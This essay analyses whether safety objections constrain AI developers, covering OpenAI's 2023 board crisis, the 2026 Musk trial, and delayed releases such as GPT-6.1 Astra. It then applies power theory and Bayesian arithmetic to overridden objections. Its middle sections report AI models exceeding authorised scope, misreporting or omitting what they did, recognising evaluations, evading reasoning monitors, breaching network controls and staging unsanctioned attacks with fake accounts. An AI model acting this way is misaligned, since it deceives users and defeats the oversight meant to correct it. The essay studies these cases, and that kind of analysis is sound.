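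These concessions did not hold up well. Altman was back on the board in less than four months, and OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's readiness for very advanced AI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' "kind of safety experience". OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, along with the superalignment team. However, it also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in August 2024, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, though as a serving director he was partly assessing his own work.

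The claim that *any* board would have lost is the weakest part of the argument, because this one made so many avoidable mistakes. It accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example and gave Microsoft no time to prepare. It appointed two interim chief executives in a weekend, apparently without making sure that the first, Murati, agreed with the dismissal. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, even though much of their evidence had come from her. If they could not satisfy her, they were unlikely to persuade employees who had seen none of that evidence.

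Signing the letter also did not mean opposing safety or oversight. Campbell cared enough about safety to leave when her team closed, and she too had understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to the trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. Some employees were protecting their shares, and some were probably loyal to Altman. Others wanted the company to survive and had heard no good reason to let it fail. If the board had published three or four documented lies by Altman, this last group would have found it much harder to sign.

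We can only guess how much difference better preparation would have made. It would have taken time and involved more people, and Sutskever feared that Altman would find out and stop the dismissal. The directors needed secrecy to reach a vote, but it left them with nobody else ready to support them afterwards. Even a well-prepared board would have depended on Microsoft's computers. It might have held out with a candidate whom the staff respected and Nadella would accept, but then Nadella would in effect have had a say in who ran OpenAI.

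A board that is too weak to replace its chief executive can still be strong enough to delay a release. Delaying a model by a month is a much smaller demand than dismissing the chief executive, because employees keep their leader and a share sale can still go ahead. Few of the 747 employees would have threatened to resign over a delay, and Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them jobs.

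However, the board's later power to delay releases on safety grounds is connected to its power to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal is the directors' final sanction if he ignores an instruction to delay or fails to tell them about a launch, and Altman and every director who has joined since 2023 know that his dismissal that year was reversed. The power to delay is therefore most reliable when the chief executive is willing to comply, and least reliable when he would rather fight and his staff would follow him. The events of November 2023 are strong evidence about a chief executive who resists with his staff's support, but weak evidence about one who is willing to comply.

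### The verdict of May 2026

Most of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, but the case did not settle who was right. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had missed the time limits for his claims, which were two to three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

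The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) called this a decision "essentially on a technicality". The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or rule on Musk's central claim, that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

Even a verdict on the substance would not have settled the question about the board. The dismissal came up at the trial mainly as evidence of how Altman ran the company. A court can decide a board's legal powers, but nobody had contested those. The court had no good way to decide whether the employees would really have left, or whether they would have stayed if the directors had shown them Sutskever's memo.

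The testimony is more useful than the verdict, though the witnesses had personal interests in the matter. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute, Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, and Altman was defending his job. Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Musk has said he will appeal, but the appeal would concern a missed filing deadline, so the judges will have no reason to decide which witnesses to believe.

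## AI releases delayed or dropped after safety objections

OpenAI's directors failed to keep Altman out, but in 2026 developers held back several products on safety grounds. The held-back products are the best evidence that safety objections have some force. Each case needs checking, because a company can claim caution as the reason for a delay that would have happened anyway, or release a product with the same fault a few weeks later under a new version number.

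### GPT-6.1 Astra and its two failings

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the model had not quite met the company's bar for staying within what a user had authorised, or for how it reported its work to the user.

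Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* repeats examples of the model's behavior from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also inaccurately described what it had and had not done. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not say which ones.

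The two failings are more dangerous together. If an agent deletes files without permission and reports it, the user can restore them from a backup, but if the agent leaves the deletion out of its report, the user may not notice until the backup is gone too.

The problem with scope was not easy to fix. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that has learned to work around obstacles will probably also work around some that exist for a good reason, such as a missing permission, so the problem may have been partly a side effect of an improvement customers wanted.

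Jain publicly explained the decision to scrap Astra 6.1, but that doesn't establish who made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or someone he had designated. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government took part. He credits OpenAI for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it.

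By waiting, OpenAI lost a flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Bensinger (2026) had reported earlier that month, in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, that OpenAI was already struggling to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, and answered that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. OpenAI could also have sought publicity in ways that did less harm to its business.

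Still, OpenAI gave up relatively little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model it would have replaced, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for only 25 days, and OpenAI had introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the most expensive part of the work, for use in later versions.

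The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade. In November OpenAI wrote of "holding back" models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which is a better description than the headlines' "scrapped".

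### Whether the objection bound GPT-6.2 Astra

Shelving one version of a model achieves little if the next has the same fault. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, after shelving the model, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression while it continued refining the underlying model. OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 partly show whether that work succeeded.

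The problem of scope seems to have shrunk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in some areas, so OpenAI had probably reversed much of that decline.

The results on honest reporting were less good. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for a summary of twelve contracts might get a summary of eleven, with no warning that the twelfth would not open. This resembles what Jain objected to in September, though leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than falsely claiming to have done something.

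OpenAI disclosed the problem and added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. Developers who build the model into their own products presumably have to write similar instructions themselves.

The objection partly constrained the next release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its reports to users were less truthful than GPT-6 Astra's in two tests. If the standard in September was to be at least as truthful as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 missed it in those tests. If the standard was a fixed score, GPT-6.2 may have met it, but outsiders can't check because they don't know which two evaluations GPT-6.1 did badly in. Those may not be the two tests in which GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

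The better results on scope also deserve some suspicion. The system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may respect limits there that it would ignore in ordinary work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats similar scores as a decline.

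Mowshowitz's survey of users' reactions, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives this some support. It calls "mission creep" common in the new model and describes the feedback as mostly negative. People who write about a model online are a poor sample of its users, and a model can do more than the user wanted without doing anything the user forbade. But these are roughly the complaints one would expect if OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of scope.

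Honest reporting also mattered more for GPT-6.2 Astra than for any earlier release, because it was the first model OpenAI sold that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The system card describes how such a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and how the resulting errors could weaken the safety measures for future models. Because Astra tends not to mention a missing file, its accounts of experiments would be slightly less reliable than its predecessor's.

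### The August pause on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed development of one model that summer, before anyone outside the company was using it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

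In a separate finding on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. It explained this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

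OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording put the burden of proof on showing safety, as Thiokol's engineers had wanted before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's evidence was preliminary, and under its framework, that was a reason to stop. The framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so the finding served as an objection that triggered those safeguards.

The August pause is better evidence for the power of a rule than of an overseer. OpenAI's accounts do not describe anyone who wanted to continue and was overruled. The company was also under pressure from the Hugging Face affair and would have had trouble explaining why it was carrying on as before.

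OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its finding, but it is hard to say how long the pause delayed the release because OpenAI had not given a launch date beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported only that the pause could delay a release whose timing was unclear. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was open about its plan to release the model eventually.

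The model changed during those weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and described what the company had added. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could stop a customer's task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

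OpenAI also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The tests gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Different tests by the UK's AI Security Institute gave a less reassuring result. On 28 September, the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes examples from the report, including fake accounts that the model used to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI may have fixed the July failure better than the general tendency behind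 it.

The most far-reaching new step is probably the alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. It lets OpenAI reject a model before employees depend on it and before anyone has planned a launch. OpenAI mentions the evaluation in a single phrase of its safety overview, without specifying a pass mark or who could waive it. In a statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain applied the "extremely high bar" to release to users, so OpenAI may still consider a model that fails to meet it good enough for its own researchers.

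An incident on 20 September tested the 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious alarm. A research model got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the training run. The alarm may not have had the highest priority, but if it did, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. The warning did then lead OpenAI to halt training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models.

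### Mythos and the difference between a block and a delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos model to the public. It withheld Mythos because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to a BBC report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. In June Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

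A model described as "held back" after a safety objection may have been blocked, delayed or changed. The public never gets a blocked product, and gets a delayed one later but unchanged. A product changed because of the objection may still be released on time. Anthropic blocked the unrestricted Mythos for the general public and offered a changed version after a wait of about two months. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and restricted its cyber abilities. It also blocked one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which delayed its customers' next upgrade.

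Whether an objection succeeded depends on what the objector asked for. For example, one Anthropic engineer might have written in April that the public should not have Mythos until it had strong limits on hacking, and another that no version should be released in 2026. With the June release, the company would have upheld the first objection and reversed the second. If it had recorded only "concerns about Mythos," it could later claim to have satisfied both engineers.

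No such memo is public, and Anthropic may have withheld Mythos without any internal dispute. Starting in May, the White House also blocked Anthropic from expanding access to the model. Mowshowitz, in *AI #167*, calls this a veto and doubts that it was legal. The White House's refusal is a stronger example of oversight than Anthropic's original decision, because the company wanted to expand access and someone else stopped it. The refusal also makes the rest of the case harder to interpret, because Anthropic's own restraint was no longer the only thing keeping Mythos from more users.

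### Adult mode and the problem of credit

The same difficulty is worse with "adult mode", OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. In January 2026 the company's council of outside advisers unanimously opposed it. OpenAI still intended to go ahead, but in March it shelved the project indefinitely.

By then employees and investors had joined the advisers in opposing the chatbot because they were worried about risks to minors, unhealthy emotional dependence and whether such a product fitted OpenAI's mission, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises a Financial Times report. There were also technical objections. OpenAI had already delayed the launch while people inside the company argued over whether to drop it. OpenAI said it stopped because hard data were lacking and it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with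 AI affect people.

The council objected to adult mode early and OpenAI dropped it, but this does not show that the objection caused the decision. The usual test is to ask what would have happened without the objection. That test fails when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose that the investors, the staff and the technical problems would each have been enough to stop adult mode. If any one of them had been absent, OpenAI would still have dropped it because of the other two. The test would then imply that none of them made a difference, even though the product would have launched if all three had been absent.

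One could instead divide the credit using the Shapley value from game theory. For every order in which the objections could arrive, the credit goes to the one that changes the decision, and each objection's share is its average across all the orders. If any one of three objections would have been enough, the first to arrive always changes the decision. Each objection comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

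Now suppose that OpenAI would have given way to its investors alone, or to the council and the staff together, but not to the council or the staff alone. The investors then decide the outcome in four of the six orders, and the council and the staff in one each, so the investors' share doubles to two-thirds and the council's falls to a sixth. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on an assumption about whom OpenAI would have listened to, which is what the calculation was meant to determine.

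OpenAI heard the council's objection in January and still planned to launch, so the objection alone was not enough to stop the launch at that point. It may still have mattered later. Employees could cite it in their own arguments, and in March the Wall Street Journal reported on the advisers' concerns, a report that may have made investors more nervous. The fairest description is that OpenAI overruled the council in January and reached the outcome the council wanted two months later, for a mixture of reasons that outsiders can't separate.

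The GPT-6.1 Astra case has a milder form of the same problem, because OpenAI had other reasons to shelve the model. It did so days after halting training on its strongest models. An OpenAI model had also got into an Australian health database, and Altman had just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been awkward that week, even for executives who thought the test results were tolerable. The safety team's findings were a good reason to stop, but OpenAI might have released the model despite them in a quieter month.

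### A test for an upheld objection

To judge whether an objection changed a release, readers can look at when it was raised, what the developer lost because of it, what reason the developer gave, and what the developer released afterwards.

The objection should be dated before the decision, and preferably before the company's other reasons for waiting. Adult mode is a good example by this standard, because OpenAI's intention to proceed was known and the council opposed it two months before it was shelved. For GPT-6.1 Astra, only the date of the announcement is public, so outsiders can't check the order of events.

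What a company gives up by delaying a release has to be measured against the plan it had before the objection. Measured against OpenAI's October target, GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed by about two and a half to seven weeks, and the company also had an embarrassing conference. A company that would have missed its date anyway, because the servers weren't ready, gives up nothing by announcing a safety delay. It may even gain some goodwill, and companies are more likely to publicise delays that make them look responsible. A delay that takes little from the company can still prevent harm, but it is weak evidence that the objector could have won one that required a real sacrifice.

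The developer's stated reason should match the objection and be specific enough for someone to check later. The two failings OpenAI cited for GPT-6.1 Astra meet this standard fairly well, though they would meet it better if OpenAI had named the evaluations. Its reason for shelving adult mode, the lack of research, fits the worry about emotional dependence but does not obviously answer the worry about minors. OpenAI could publish a reassuring study of adults and revive the project without addressing the worry about minors.

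Whether an objection succeeded can depend on what the company releases later. Suppose the company with the hypothetical coding agent scraps its March release because the agent misused passwords in 4 of every 1,000 jobs, when the limit was 1. In April it releases a new version that does so in 3 of every 1,000. The review group head's objection has led to a month's delay and a somewhat safer agent, but the company has still overruled her on the limit. Anyone who stopped following the case in March would have counted it as a complete success for her.

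By this standard, OpenAI seems to have upheld the objection to GPT-6.1 Astra on scope, if the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra can be trusted. It upheld the objection on truthful reporting for seven weeks, then released a model with a related fault. To show how much of the original fault remained, OpenAI would have to publish the shelved model's scores on the two tests of unmentioned obstacles alongside those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

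## What an overridden objection proves about an overseer's power

The testers who thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off did not stop its release, and OceanGate's inspector did not stop its dives. It is tempting to conclude from such cases that the people who objected had no power. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. An overseer has power over a release only if its objection changes what the developer would otherwise have done.
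2. In this case the overseer objected, and the developer did what it would have done anyway.
3. So the overseer had no power in this case.
4. So the overseer has no power over this developer's releases in general.

Step 3 follows from the two premises. Step 4 also needs a reason to think that the developer treats the overseer's other objections in the same way. One overridden objection shows that the overseer had no effect on that decision, but it would take many more to show that the overseer has little effect in general.

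The second premise is also harder to establish than it seems, because it is about what the developer would have done without the objection. If, as Google said, internal debates led it to launch Bard as a limited experiment, then the internal critics changed the launch even though they didn't stop it.

### Power as a difference in probability

The first premise is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957), which is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most would have gone straight.

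Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities and called it *M*, from the German word *Macht*. For an overseer of AI releases it would be:

*M* = P(the developer changes the release, if the overseer objects) − P(the developer changes the release, if the overseer does not object)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so asking gives the professor no power. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so *M* is 0.98.

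The second probability, the chance of a delay when nobody objects, is easy to forget. Suppose a company delays 60% of releases when its safety team objects, but also delays 50% of comparable releases when nobody objects, because its engineers often run late. The team's *M* is only 0.1. If another company delays 30% of releases when its safety team objects and never delays otherwise, that team's *M* is 0.3, so it has three times as much power.

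Defining power as a probability also limits what one override can prove. An overseer with an *M* of 0.7 at that second company would still lose three times in ten. Step 3 is therefore true only in the sense that the objection did not change this outcome, and the overseer may still have had a good chance of changing it.

Dahl also argued that power is specific to a subject. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 followed their positions. Of the 12 most influential on tax and economic policy, six were among the 12 least influential on foreign policy. A safety team might get extra safeguards whenever it asks for them but never change a launch date. OpenAI's staff lost the argument about having only a week to test GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence about what the company would have done if the tests had found something alarming.

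Dahl also says that one person can have power over another only if there is some connection between them. Thiokol's engineers had no connection with the officials who launched Challenger, so the launch does not show that those officials would have ignored the engineers.

Dahl himself pointed out a weakness in the Senate ranking. Nobody had recorded what each senator did before a vote, so he and his colleagues used the votes instead. A senator who took no position and guessed which way the majority would go would have ranked at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a reviewer who objects only to releases that the executives already mean to delay will appear to win every time. Another reviewer might object only when a launch is certain, to have the objection on file in case something goes wrong. Those objections would always be overridden, which would be little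 evidence of what a serious attempt could have achieved.

### Plans dropped before anyone objects

An overseer's biggest successes may involve no objection. A product team that expects a refusal may drop its plan or add safeguards before the reviewers see it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of adjustment the rule of anticipated reactions.

Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. But officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react, and they avoided policies they might have to reverse. A count of forced changes would have missed nearly all of the public's influence.

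Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the same idea against Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Dahl had studied New Haven, where a citizens' commission neither made proposals of its own nor vetoed any of the mayor's. He took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might just as well have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. Dahl himself had noticed that the mayor was skilled at estimating what the commission would accept.

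The hypothetical company with the coding agent illustrates how large the effect might be. Suppose it considers 20 releases over two years, and its product teams abandon ten because they expect the head of the review group to refuse them. She objects to four of the other ten, and the chief executive overrules her on three. Her file records one success in four objections. But if she would have refused the ten abandoned releases, she affected 11 of the 14 releases she was against. The file includes only the cases in which a team misjudged her or thought it could win.

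Defenders of almost any weak overseer can use this argument, because they can always claim that the overseer prevented plans that never existed. They need evidence that the plans existed, such as an e-mail in which a product manager gives up a feature because the safety team would never approve it. Companies also abandon plans because of cost, the law or the fear of bad publicity, and an overseer deserves no credit when they do so for those reasons.

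Trying to get around an overseer can also be evidence of the overseer's power, since people rarely bother to avoid a reviewer they can ignore. When Microsoft bypassed the joint board in India, someone at the company may have feared a refusal, though the board may also just have been slow.

Anticipation can also make an overseer look stronger than it is. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, give the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes all of them, but that does not give the president power over it. The same is true of an overseer who asks only for what the chief executive will readily grant.

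Bachrach and Baratz also wrote about disputes that never begin. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to safe issues through a community's prevailing values, rules and procedures. In one of their examples, school administrators in a small town kept quiet about their grievances. They knew that the town's leaders held different values and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

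A safety framework can unintentionally leave some decisions outside an overseer's authority. A review group at OpenAI that worked only within the Preparedness Framework and the required tests of early 2025 could have won every objection it made and still had no say over the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Never being overridden is therefore as ambiguous a sign of an overseer's power as being overridden.

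Critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that one can observe the grievance and the customs that suppress it. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that the concept of a nondecision was suggestive but had never become a useful tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. He is at least partly right about AI companies. Somebody decided what OpenAI's framework would cover and which tests would be compulsory, and an investigator can ask who did and whether anyone objected.

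Overrides can also weaken an overseer, whatever they reveal about its earlier strength. Bachrach and Baratz observe that threats lose credibility if nobody ever carries them out. Teams that expect a refusal drop their plans only if they believe the refusal would stop them. A product team that watches the chief executive overrule the review group in March has less reason to abandon its own doubtful plan in April. Even if the March override was a rare exception, it could still make later overrides more likely.

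### What rare vetoes do to legislation

The US president's veto is a kind of objection that political scientists have studied in great detail. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can enact it only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. For very important bills at times when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the figure was as high as 20%.

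Cameron distinguishes the power to veto from actual vetoes. Congress often changes a bill beforehand so that the president will sign it. The president vetoes a bill when Congress misjudges what he will accept, or when both sides gamble on an override attempt. According to a summary of Cameron's book on veto bargaining, Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills that it passed again after a veto.

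Congress succeeded in about 45% of its attempts to override a veto. In 1947, for example, it enacted the Taft–Hartley Act, a major labour law, over President Truman's veto by 331 votes to 83 in the House and 68 to 25 in the Senate. The override shows that more than two-thirds of each chamber opposed Truman on labour law that year. It doesn't show that his veto was worthless, as the reasoning above would imply, because he could still block or reshape bills with narrower support.

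This comparison makes most AI overseers look more powerful than they are. Congress has to assemble a large majority to override a president, while OpenAI's leadership faces no formal obstacle to rejecting its advisory group's recommendation. An objection that the decision owner can dismiss so easily doesn't give anyone much reason to change a plan in advance.

A veto can also be useful as a threat. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, used 443 bills to compare two theories of how veto threats work. In one, the president makes a public pledge that would be damaging to break. The evidence better fitted the other, in which Congress is unsure what the president will accept, and he uses a threat to warn that he may refuse the version it prefers. A president who would have signed that version can sometimes win a concession by bluffing, because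 Congress can't tell whether he means it. An adviser with no veto can't bluff in this way, though one who is hard to replace might threaten to resign.

Most vetoes are trivial, so counting them is a poor way to measure the veto power. In the same Congress that passed Taft–Hartley, Truman also vetoed a bill for the relief of the legal guardian of a boy called Hunter Hoagland. Grover Cleveland vetoed 304 bills in his first term, mostly to deny benefits to individual veterans who did not qualify. A safety team could likewise have a 90% success rate after winning nine arguments about the wording of a system card and losing the one about whether to release the model.

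Cameron admits that the veto's overall effect on legislation is still unclear, because every president has had one. Outsiders have the same difficulty when they try to work out what an AI company would have done without its safety team.

### Advisers and mistaken objections

Many overseers never had the power to stop anything. Bachrach and Baratz separate power, which rests on the threat of a penalty, from influence, which changes someone's course without a threat. Under OpenAI's rules, its Safety Advisory Group has influence at most. If the company's leaders rejected one of the group's recommendations, that would confirm that it has no veto, which OpenAI has already published. It would also be some evidence about the group's influence, but not much, because even a good adviser can expect to be overruled quite often when the decision-maker has other things to weigh.

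The objector may also be wrong. If every objection succeeded, a company's most cautious reviewer would in effect decide what it released. Suppose the head of the review group objects that the coding agent misused passwords in 4 of every 1,000 test jobs. Her objection prompts the engineers to check the test, and they find that a fault in it produced three of the four cases. She is not convinced, but the chief executive releases the agent. Although he overruled her, he took her seriously enough to have the evidence examined, and he was right on that evidence.

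Overrides are hard to judge fairly after an accident, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. If 100 reviewers each warn, correctly, that a release has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and their companies overrule them all, about ten of the releases will go badly. In those cases the reviewer will look prescient and the company reckless. The other 90 reviewers will look timid or be forgotten. Yet all 100 companies took the same risk on equally good evidence. Whether they should have taken it depends on how bad the harm would be and what the release was worth.

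The accidents are even weaker evidence of how much power the reviewers had. All 100 were overridden, including the 90 whose companies were lucky enough to avoid an accident. A disaster can help show that an objector was right, and it makes the case famous, but it adds nothing to the evidence that the objector lacked power.

### How far one override should change an opinion

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much an overridden objection should change an estimate of the overseer's power. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, although how often objections succeed can be measured at some regulators.

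Suppose that an overseer must be one of two kinds. A powerless overseer's objections change the outcome 5% of the time, and an effective overseer's do so 70% of the time. An outsider who knows nothing else gives each kind a probability of 50%. The company then overrules an objection. That would happen 95% of the time to a powerless overseer and 30% of the time to an effective one, so the probability that this overseer is powerless becomes:

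(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

The override is real evidence, but it leaves about one chance in four that the overseer is effective.

The calculation suits someone who began following the objection before knowing how it would end, such as an employee in the meeting. But most people hear about an objection because somebody leaked it or sued, and people who lost an argument have more reason to talk than people who won. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 objections from each kind of overseer if 80% of overrides became public but only 10% of upheld objections did.

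| | Powerless overseer | Effective overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 950 | 300 |
| Overridden and public | 760 | 240 |
| Upheld | 50 | 700 |
| Upheld and public | 5 | 70 |
| Overrides as a share of public cases | 99% | 77% |

Someone who relied on the news would think that even the effective overseer loses 77% of the time. A publicised override is therefore only slightly more typical of a powerless overseer than of an effective one, and it raises the probability that the overseer is powerless from 50% to about 56% (0.993 / (0.993 + 0.774)).

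This correction assumes that reporters will find something to write about any large AI company, so the appearance of a story is not itself evidence. An outsider who knew that the overseer had made only one objection could go back to 76%, but one who doesn't know the number of objections should stay closer to 56%.

The study of veto threats had a similar imbalance, but a deliberate one. Cameron and colleagues included all 162 vetoed bills of more than minor importance, but only 281 of the roughly 2,100 such bills that presidents signed. Vetoed bills therefore make up 37% of the sample, although presidents vetoed only about 7% of such bills. The researchers knew how many signed bills they had left out, so they could correct for this by giving the signed bills more weight. Newspaper readers can't make the same correction because they don't know how many upheld objections they have missed.

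In this example, an upheld objection is stronger evidence than an override, because a powerless overseer rarely wins. An objection is 14 times as likely to be upheld with an effective overseer (70%) as with a powerless one (5%). An outsider who followed the objection from the start and saw it upheld should raise the probability that the overseer is effective from 50% to 93%.

But companies like to announce their own restraint. Suppose that 80% of upheld objections become public and only 20% of overrides do. Of 1,000 objections by a powerless overseer, the public would hear about 40 that were upheld and 190 that were overridden, so 17% of the public cases would be upheld objections. For an effective overseer, it would hear about 560 upheld and 60 overridden, or 90% upheld. The ratio falls from 14 to about 5, and the probability that the overseer is effective rises only to 84%.

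OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra should be discounted in this way, and probably further, because an overseer may not have caused the decision. The ratio of 14 depends heavily on assuming that powerless overseers win only 5% of the time. If a company often delays releases for its own reasons and credits its safety team, a powerless team might seem to win 25% of the time. The ratio would then be 2.8, even before any correction for publicity.

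Dividing overseers into the powerless and the effective is a simplification, since one that wins a quarter of its objections fits neither description well. The division exaggerates how quickly a few cases can settle which kind an overseer is. Even without this simplification, the same override deserves very different weight depending on how an outsider heard of it.

### Overrides that are strong evidence

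An override is much stronger evidence of powerlessness if the overseer had a formal veto, because someone with an effective veto should almost never lose. If such an overseer's chance of losing is 2% instead of 30%, and the outsider did not hear of the case through selective publicity, one override raises the probability of powerlessness to 98%. For an adviser whom a sensible chief executive might overrule half the time, it raises the probability only to 66%. Stockton Rush's refusal to obey OceanGate's mission director during a dive is therefore good evidence that the director's veto was worthless against him. An override is weaker evidence when the veto's own rules provide for one, as with Taft–Hartley, because even someone with an effective veto will then sometimes lose.

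The subject of an objection matters because an overseer may have power over one subject but not another. OpenAI overrode the GPT-4o testers' objection to the model's personality, but it might have treated a warning about biological weapons differently. An overridden warning about deaths is direct evidence about an overseer's power, because overseers exist to make that kind of objection.

A written answer to the objection, dated before the release, also lets others judge whether the decision owner had a better argument or just more seniority. Without one, it is harder to believe that the decision owner overruled the objection because of the evidence. David Lochridge, for example, never got a formal answer to his report on OceanGate's submersible. A written answer proves less if the decision owner gives the same one to every objection.

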